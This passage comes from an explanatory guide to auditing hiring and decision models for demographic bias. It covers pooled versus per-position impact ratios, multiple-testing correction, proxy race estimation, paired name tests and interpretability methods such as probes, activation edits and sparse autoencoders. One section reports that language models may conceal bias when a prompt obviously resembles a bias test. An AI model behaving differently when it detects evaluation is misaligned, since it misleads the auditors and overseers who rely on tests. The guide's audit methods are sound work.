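An investigator must also choose carefully which outcome to count. The impact ratio compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome, which in Amsterdam meant not being flagged for investigation. The original model left 47% of non-Dutch applicants and 65% of Dutch applicants unflagged, a ratio of 0.72. But if a model flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, 98% and 99% are unflagged, so the ratio is 0.99 even though members of the first group are twice as likely to be investigated.

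### Pooled results that hid bias in hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study of a working hiring system, shows how the choice of which data to combine can reverse a result. It analysed about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. On average, the models recommended about 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

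When the researchers pooled all the positions, they found no disparity that would fail the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A previous study by pymetrics' own researchers had reported similar pooled results.

Pooling results across jobs can cancel out opposite biases. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If it recommended 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 and 40 of 100 for finance jobs, each group would get 100 recommendations from 200 applications. The ratio of Black to white recommendation rates would be 1.0 overall but 0.5 for finance jobs.

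Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, as long as at least 30 applicants had identified themselves as members of the group being tested. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions.

#### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Some of those 136 could be false alarms. If the models treated everyone alike, roughly 2.5% of the 772 tests, or about 19, would still show a significant gap against Black applicants by chance. To address this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows.

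The correction uses p-values, each of which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups truly had the same selection rate. Suppose an investigator tests five positions and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. She compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value below its limit is 0.021, so she treats that result and the two with smaller p-values as significant. The fourth, 0.045, would have been significant on its own but is above its limit of 0.04. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at or below 5%.

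After the correction, 82 of the positions tested (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and below 1% for Hispanic and white applicants. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to the affected positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

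Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in law, because an agency or a rejected applicant usually challenges one employer's practice rather than hundreds at once. They recommend that auditors test each position separately. Official guidance on New York City's hiring audit law appears to take the opposite approach, merging a vendor's data from several employers.

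The study does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. But the results cast doubt on tests done only during development. The earlier "cooperative audit" by outside academics had confirmed that pymetrics constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact in training. As in Amsterdam, a model that looks fair on its developer's data may not stay fair with new applicants.

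#### The same people, rejected repeatedly

Comparisons between groups can also miss the harm to individuals who are rejected for every position they apply to. Of the applicants who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If four unconnected models each rejected 42% of applicants, all four would reject the same person only about 3% of the time. The researchers did this calculation more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, were rejected every time.

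Rejections by different employers were not independent, partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for other applications within 330 days. Some employers shared a model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. In a simulation, none of the 939 applicants was rejected by all 495 models. But an applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

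The researchers suggest that relying on one vendor causes the excess. They compared this with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, in which repeated rejections were as common as chance would predict. But the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unconnected employers would tend to reject the weakest ones repeatedly.

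#### An agreement without a veto

The study depended on data that pymetrics provided voluntarily, and the contract is a useful model for other investigators. The company could read a paper 30 days before publication and ask for up to 30 more days to file patents. It could require the removal of its confidential information, which the contract defined narrowly as material supplied in writing and clearly marked confidential, but it couldn't block the findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problem and have the paper mention its efforts. The university had to restrict access to the data and delete them when the agreement ended.

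### When group labels are missing

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants their race, so an employer could keep its positions out of the analysis by not allowing the question. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing labels. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they left out positions with too few labels to test and affected people who hadn't stated their race.

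Missing labels can also distort the result for a single position. Suppose 50 Black and 50 white applicants state their race, and the model selects 20 of the Black applicants and 30 of the white applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67. Another 100 applicants don't answer, and the model selects 50 of them. Even if the investigator knew that half of this group was Black, the true selection rate for all Black applicants could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. She can narrow the range only by making an assumption about the applicants who didn't answer, for example that they were selected at about the same rate as applicants of the same race who did.

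An auditor who estimates race from surnames and addresses usually starts with the racial mix of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with that surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is then 75%. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

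Even random mistakes in estimates of people's race make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a model selects 40% of 1,000 Black applicants and 60% of 1,000 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If the method gives 30% of each group the wrong label, the group labeled Black contains 700 Black and 300 white applicants, and its selection rate is 46%. The rate for the group labeled white is 54%. The ratio rises to 0.85, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so the model passes when it should have failed.

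Mistakes in estimating race that follow income or geography can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model selects 60% of applicants from rich areas and 40% from poor ones, whatever their race, and Black and white applicants are equally likely to come from rich areas. A method that labelled everyone in the rich areas white and everyone in the poor areas Black would report a ratio of 0.67, although the true ratio is 1. Real methods are less crude, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* describes false disparities that can arise in this way. If some applicants have stated their race, an investigator can compare their answers with the estimates and check whether the method makes more mistakes about people the model rejected than about people it selected.

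## Testing with cases that differ in one characteristic

An investigator who has no data on applicants' race can test a model with fictional applicants. In a paired test, she gives the model two applications that are identical except for one characteristic, or a signal of it such as a name, and compares the results. Because she chose the signal herself, she doesn't have to estimate each applicant's race. With a language model, she needs only black-box access.

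### From fictitious CVs to language models

For an influential study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), CVs with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries. The review found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time.

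An employer who received the same CV under two names would probably notice, so field experimenters also vary other details and average over many employers. A language model carries nothing over between separate requests, so an investigator can submit the same CV twice and change only the name.

### Designing the test

The investigator first chooses a decision to test, which should be the one the deployer uses the model for. If the hospital asks its language model for a grade, she should also ask for a grade, because asking for a yes-or-no answer or a suggested salary may give a different result.

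Next, the investigator needs base cases that the model could plausibly accept or reject. If it accepts nearly everyone, its decisions can't differ much between groups. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave each CV a small weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, so that scores could rise as well as fall.

She then adds the signal. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from lists based on voter registration and mortgage records. Using many names keeps one unusual name from skewing the result. Pronouns, hobbies, dialect, recorded accents and colleges can also serve as signals. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tests college alongside race and sex, but changing the college may also change how qualified the applicant is.

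Auditors must put every group's names on the same CVs. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe their own mistake on this point. In a side test of reworded instructions, they found an apparent racial gap of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, which shrank to 0.01 when they compared the groups on the same applications.

If the model compares several candidates at once, the investigator also has to vary their order. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic signal. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested each CV with 80 different Indian names. It found no overall effect of names on scores but a significant effect of position in side-by-side comparisons. Tan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

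Finally, she should send some prompts more than once. Language models choose words partly at random, and setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. If the same CV under the same name gets a different decision 5% of the time, she should expect decisions to differ between names about as often by chance alone.

### Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

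Suppose the hospital's language model reads 200 applications, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. It invites both versions of 90 applications and neither version of 80. In 20 pairs it invites only the man, and in 10 only the woman. Pairs with the same decision add nothing to the gap, which depends on the other 30:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man succeeded, c the number in which only the woman did, and n the number of pairs. The gap is 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percentage points, and the standard error is 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.3 to 10.3 points. This includes zero, so the test can't rule out equal treatment. With 1,000 applications and the same proportions, the interval would be 2.6 to 7.4 points.

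If the investigator had treated the 400 CVs as coming from 400 unrelated people, the z-test's standard error would have been about 5 points. Pairing the two versions of each CV nearly halves it, because both versions usually get the same answer.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

The result here is 81 ÷ 30 = 2.7, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

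Gao and colleagues used this method on a much larger scale. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job advertisements and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a candidate a phone interview. Out of 24,024 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named candidates (510 ÷ 24,024).

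Each advertisement supplied four pairs, whose results may be related. The researchers therefore drew advertisements at random, with replacement, until they had a new sample of the original size. They did this 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of these gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same range the simple formula gives.

When the model outputs a number, such as a score or salary, the investigator averages the differences within pairs. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

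### Why studies disagree about which group models favour

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias and 13 of them for bias by sex. These are six of them, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
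| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

The oldest model favoured white and male names, while every later one favoured Black and female names or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to make models behave acceptably caused the change, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause. Differences in model age can't explain all the disagreement between studies. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites two earlier studies that tested overlapping sets of models on similar employment tasks and reached opposite conclusions about women and minorities.

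The bias an audit finds can also depend on the task it tests. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, up to three times as likely in some cases, but recommended lower pay for her. An auditor who tested only hiring would report bias against men and miss the bias against women in pay.

Lukk found a smaller reversal when 14 models judged requests for financial help. The models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and Asian claimants 0.05 more, when rating requests one at a time from 1 to 5. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than white claimants and Black claimants about level with white claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, with 40,726 requests to five newer models.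 None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Their hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but their lending and triage data were not.

The instructions and the job advertisement may also affect which gender a model prefers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. It suggests that contrary results may come from how researchers frame the task or from gendered language in job descriptions.

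#### When the wording does the work

A fourth explanation is that studies of the same characteristic, such as sex, change different details in their test cases. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

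One of those models, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women in the interview decisions that Gao and colleagues tested. The difference may come from the task, or from the wording of the CVs in the salary study, which used phrases such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman.

Keita and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns by giving male names the female wording, and female names the male wording, on 300 of the CVs. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male wording raised its salary estimates by 1.0%, while a male name, title and pronouns made no statistically clear difference. In the three other models they tested this way, the male name, title and pronouns alone added 1.2% to 1.5%. So GPT-4o-mini's higher salaries for men probably came from the wording. That could still disadvantage real women if they, or the people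 who write their references, tend to use the wording that led to lower estimates.

### Signals left in anonymised CVs

Employers sometimes remove names from CVs before screening, and Tan and colleagues tested the effect of the details that remain. They wrote 100 CVs without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version might list Tamil as a language, and another might list volunteering at a mosque.

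The 18 models compared each version with the plain CV and, separately, scored every CV from 1 to 100. The researchers then counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Chinese men most often came first among the eight groups on both measures. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons and Malay women in the scoring. The gap between a model's most and least favoured groups averaged about 6 percentage points.

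That last figure should be read with caution because the best and worst of eight groups will differ somewhat by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that measures of spread across several groups can make noise look like bias. However, Tan and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement between models in the order of the groups, which chance would not produce.

Candidates' languages were the strongest clue to their ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash still identified ethnicity almost perfectly when languages were the only added detail left, but did very badly without them. Hobbies and activities revealed candidates' sex.

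The models' choices could reflect the usefulness of Mandarin or a robotics club at work, rather than bias. The researchers had excluded advertisements that required a particular language, and when the CVs differed only in language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested. This makes usefulness a weaker explanation but does not rule it out, because an employer might value Mandarin without advertising for it. The study shows that models can react to such signals, but real CVs would probably produce smaller gaps because the study's additions were deliberately stereotyped.

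### Accents and dialects

If a model scores recorded interviews, an investigator can test it by changing the speaker's accent. Voice-cloning software lets her do this while keeping the words identical, though a cloned voice may sound artificial. Recordings of real people avoid that problem, but the speakers differ in more than accent.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used cloned voices with six accents to ask speech models for advice. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, answers given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those given to speakers with every other accent. Comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie 88% of the time, so testing only for rudeness would have missed the difference in helpfulness.

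These results may not apply to hiring. *VIBE* (2026) used real speech and found that accent affected advice most and reviews of job candidates least. On a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers, its measure of accent bias was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate review. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine audio models fairly robust to who was speaking, but sensitive to the language of a question and the order of the answer options.

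Written dialect can also signal a writer's ethnicity. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that language models can associate different English dialects with stereotypes. But rewriting a text in another dialect also changes its grammar and formality, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to ethnicity alone.

### Prompts that look like tests

Two CVs that differ only in the name look like a bias test, which may change how a model responds. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the people different stories, with each kind of story appearing equally often in each racial group. The typical model then split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial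 gap rose from $36 to $121.

This could mean that models hide a bias when the test is obvious, but equal shares are also the right answer when requests are identical. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by having models rank applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models tied those every time as well. Some of Lukk's $121 may also be noise. The figure averages the size of each gap regardless of which group it favoured, so random variation counts as bias, and there is more of it when the stories differ.

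Comparing identical CVs side by side is weak evidence of how a model would choose between real applicants. Submitting them one at a time avoids the tie that identical CVs create, but a short, artificial prompt can still distort the result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao, 2025) found that prompts resembling a bias evaluation changed the gender bias that models showed. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic hiring details to their prompts, they found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

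The investigator should therefore use the deployer's own instructions, a real advertisement and full-length CVs where she can. If she finds no gap, she should check that her test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

### What else the signal conveys

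A name can suggest class, education and citizenship as well as race. It can also suggest age, because first names go in and out of fashion. If a model gives "Lakisha" a lower score, any of these could be the reason. *AgentFairBench* acknowledges that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. An investigator can compare names from one ethnic group that suggest different classes or generations, to see how much of the gap remains.

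This uncertainty is more about what causes the penalty than whether it exists. An applicant with a name common among Black women loses the interview whether the model associated the name with race or with poverty. The cause matters more to a developer trying to fix the model and to a court deciding which kind of discrimination occurred.

A model may also miss the signal. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for the Native American versions and 8% for the white ones. Most of the other answers were "cannot tell". If a model doesn't associate a name with a group, equal scores show little about how it treats that group.

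Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four signals of race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". They sent 14.8 million prompts asking three models for medical, legal or salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. The result from any one signal differed from the majority result about 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex. These figures measure inconsistency rather than error, because the majority result could also be wrong.

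Models also differ in which signals affect them. In tests of AI tutors, *EduFair-Bench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B reacted more to names and GPT-5-mini more to explicit labels. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals that people really use and reporting the result for each, since opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

As in Rotterdam, altered cases can also contradict themselves. For example, a CV might have a man's name but say that the applicant captained a women's football team. Changing linked details together avoids this, but the two cases then differ in more than one respect, so the investigator has to balance realism against isolating the effect of one characteristic.

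### Equal pairs and unequal groups

A paired test of names can miss a penalty that works through a proxy, just as changing the sex on the technician's form can. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have taken a career break. The model ignores names, rejects everyone who has taken a break and invites everyone else. It invites 90 men and 60 women, so the impact ratio is 0.67, but the paired test shows no gap.

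The investigator could test the effect of the break by removing it from half the CVs, but she would then have to fill the four years with something. If she adds four years of laboratory work, she also makes the applicant more experienced, so a higher score may be fair. No paired test can determine whether the remaining penalty is justified.

### What a paired result shows about one applicant

An average gap is a poor guide to how a model treats a particular person. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same decision in 94% of the racial pairs, and it favoured the Black-named candidate in almost a third of the rest. An average gap of zero doesn't rule out bias in an individual case either. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial gap, yet it gave the two candidates different decisions in 1,775 pairs, or 7%, favouring one group in 871 and the other in 904. Some of these differences may have come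 from random variation between requests, and others from reactions to particular names.

Suppose an investigator submits the laboratory technician's application once under each of 20 women's names and 20 men's names, and the model accepts 5 of the applications with women's names and 14 of those with men's names for an invitation. The z-test gives a z-score of about 2.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the model's answer to her application depends on the sex the name suggests.

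The result doesn't prove that she lost an interview because she had a woman's name. The model also rejected 6 of the 20 men with her record, so it might have rejected her under a man's name too. The result also applies only to the model and instructions the investigator used, which may differ from those the hospital used when it rejected her.

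## Looking for bias inside the model

A paired test can show that the technician's name changes a model's answer, but not how it does so. An investigator with white-box access can look for the part of the calculation that causes the change, which is easy to find in the hospital's formula but much harder to find in a neural network.

### Models an investigator can read directly

The hospital's formula is a simple additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. In more flexible additive models, each contribution follows a curve. The curve for career breaks might stay flat for the first year and then fall, so that six months out of work doesn't affect the score but four years lowers it by 15 points. The investigator can plot the curve to see how a break of any length affects the score.

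A single decision tree is just as easy to inspect. The investigator can follow the technician's answers from question to question, then change one answer and see what result she would have gotten. This isn't practical for a model with hundreds of trees, such as Rotterdam's.

Investigators can't tell whether the calculation is fair just by reading it, because fairness also depends on who takes career breaks and how well those people do the job.

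### What feature importance leaves out

For models too large to read, developers often report feature importance, a number for each input that measures how much the model relies on it. One common method shuffles a single column of the data, so that each applicant gets someone else's value, and measures how much the model's scores change or its accuracy drops.

Suppose half the hospital's applicants have four years of experience and half have ten, and 5% of all applicants have taken a four-year career break. Shuffling the experience column changes scores by 12 points on average. Shuffling the career-break column changes them by only about 1.1 points, because most applicants have a zero in that column both before and after the shuffle. Career breaks therefore look unimportant in this ranking, even though a break lowers the score of each person who took one by 12 points.

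Importance rankings usually don't show the direction of an input's effect either. The ranking for Rotterdam's model put age first but didn't show whether younger or older people got higher scores. When several inputs carry similar information, the importance may also be split among them, so the rank of any one of Rotterdam's language inputs, for example, could understate the effect of poor Dutch. An importance ranking is useful for choosing which inputs to test, but a low rank for sex is weak evidence that a model treats women fairly.

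### Detecting a characteristic with a probe

In each of several dozen layers, a language model computes thousands of activations for every token. Usually no single activation stands for "woman", so the investigator has no equivalent of a column to shuffle. Instead, the investigator trains a probe to find out whether the activations together contain information about sex. A probe is a classifier like the one that checks training data for proxies, but its inputs are activations instead of an applicant's recorded details.

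She first runs applications with women's and men's names through the model and saves the activations from one layer. She then trains the probe on some of these activations to predict the applicant's sex. The probe typically multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Finally, she tests the probe on applications whose names weren't in its training data.

If the probe does much better than chance, the layer contains information about sex, but as with proxies, the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021) gave this warning in *Probing Classifiers*, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the information may be left over from earlier processing.

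A model's activations and its answers can contradict each other. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that interpret images. When a picture left the person's gender unclear, the models' activations associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. An investigator who relied on a probe would have predicted those answers incorrectly.

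### Editing a direction in the activations

To learn whether the model uses the information, the investigator has to change it and see whether the model's decisions change. She can start by averaging the activations for applications with women's names, doing the same for men's names, and subtracting one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and moving an activation along that direction makes it more typical of one group and less typical of the other.

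Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used such directions to move every applicant to a neutral point between the groups. In words, their formulas are:

direction = (average for one group − average for the other) ÷ the usual spread of each number, rescaled to length 1

neutral point = midpoint between the two groups' average positions along the direction

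edited activation = activation − (its position − neutral point) × direction

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (5, 5) for women and (1, 2) for men, with equal spreads. The difference between the averages is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). To find an activation's position, the investigator multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The women's average is at 7 and the men's is at 2, so the neutral point is halfway between them, at 4.5. An applicant whose activation is (6, 2) is at 6, which is 1.5 too far towards the women's side. Subtracting 1.5 times the direction changes the activation to (4.8, 1.1), which is at the neutral point.

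Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and sex together, at every token and layer. If the gap in decisions shrinks afterwards, the model was probably using something along those directions.

### The edit in a realistic hiring test

Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on 111 real CVs from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, these instructions almost eliminated the gaps between groups.

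The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These additions produced the gaps of up to 12 percentage points described earlier, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

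Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points once the prompt described Meta. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but telling them to be highly selective in hiring brought the gaps back. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page were the cause, but deleting them left gaps of similar size.

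Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Although the directions came from short invented scenarios rather than the CVs, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. The researchers could not try it on the commercial models, because it requires access to the activations.

#### Inferring race from a college

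In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated white ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap too.

A paired test couldn't have shown whether the models were reacting to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. The edit provides some evidence that it was race, because its directions came from separate scenarios that compared racial groups, not colleges. But names also suggest class, so the racial direction may contain some information about class. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains more generally that if removing either of two properties has the same effect on a model's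 behaviour, the experiment can't identify which one was responsible.

#### What the edit cost

To check for side effects, the researchers gave the edited models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and recorded how many candidates the models accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
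| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lost little general ability, except for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which deleted the directions instead of moving activations to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but the result for Gemma-3 12B is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If half the candidates were white, closing a 12-point racial gap only by accepting more white candidates would raise the overall rate by 6 points. Doing the same for men would add another 6. The rate actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more willing to accept candidates in general. An investigator who uses this method should report the overall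 acceptance rate as well as the gap.

### How strong edits can mislead

Karvonen and Marks removed a signal that was already there, which is a different test from adding a large amount of it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of those with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. Inside the model, though, the difference between the two groups' average activations grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one.

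The researchers then took 32 approved applications with white-sounding names and added the racial difference to their activations. When they added 40 times the natural difference in certain middle layers, nearly all the approvals became denials. Subtracting the difference from denied applications with Black-sounding names turned far fewer denials into approvals.

This proves that the signal can change decisions, but it doesn't show that this happens in ordinary use, since the model treated the two groups almost identically when the signal was at its natural strength. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. The check is useful, but those differences were smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by the same number produced a weaker intervention.

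The hidden signal may still matter to a bank that writes its own instructions or adapts the model. The researchers brought out a racial gap by rewording the instructions, without explicitly asking the model to discriminate, and also by giving it a little extra training. Equal approval rates under one set of instructions therefore don't guarantee equal rates under another.

A strong edit can also damage the model in ways unrelated to race, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* calls "collateral damage". When Tripathy and Buckmann tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B, the model no longer reliably answered "approve" or "deny". *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found a similar limit when models guessed patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Reversing certain neurons at five times their normal strength corrected all the misclassified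 cases tested in Qwen2.5-7B. At 20 times, 63% of the answers were "unknown".

The most active neurons did not always have the largest effect on the model's errors. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Neurons associated with Asian countries and languages were more active during this task than those associated with explicit racial labels, but reversing the racial-label neurons corrected more of the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many parts of the network, so editing a few neurons won't remove it.

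An investigator can guard against some of these mistakes by adding an unrelated direction of the same length and checking that it doesn't reverse as many decisions. She should also check that the model still distinguishes strong applications from weak ones after the edit.

### Searching for features nobody thought to test

A probe detects only the characteristic that the investigator trained it to detect. A sparse autoencoder allows a more open search. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable topic. An investigator can find a feature that responds to race and see what else triggers it.

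*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to two Gemma-2 models, using hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

The researchers tested whether the feature affected decisions by turning it up while the models assessed whether 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Turning up features associated with white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The researchers raised the features artificially, so these results, like those of the mortgage study, don't measure how much race affected ordinary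 assessments.

Turning features off reduced bias only in simple tasks. When the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. Switching off the feature cut this to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. But when the models assessed real notes or decided whether to give a patient pain medication, switching off every race feature the researchers had found shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five such tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical concepts in complex tasks.

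A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is unbiased either. Tripathy and Buckmann ran sparse autoencoders on their mortgage model and found no features that clearly represented race, even though the racial direction could reverse decisions. Labels that other researchers have given to features can also mislead. One Gemma-2 feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. An investigator should check what a feature responds to in the kind of documents the deployer uses.

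### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

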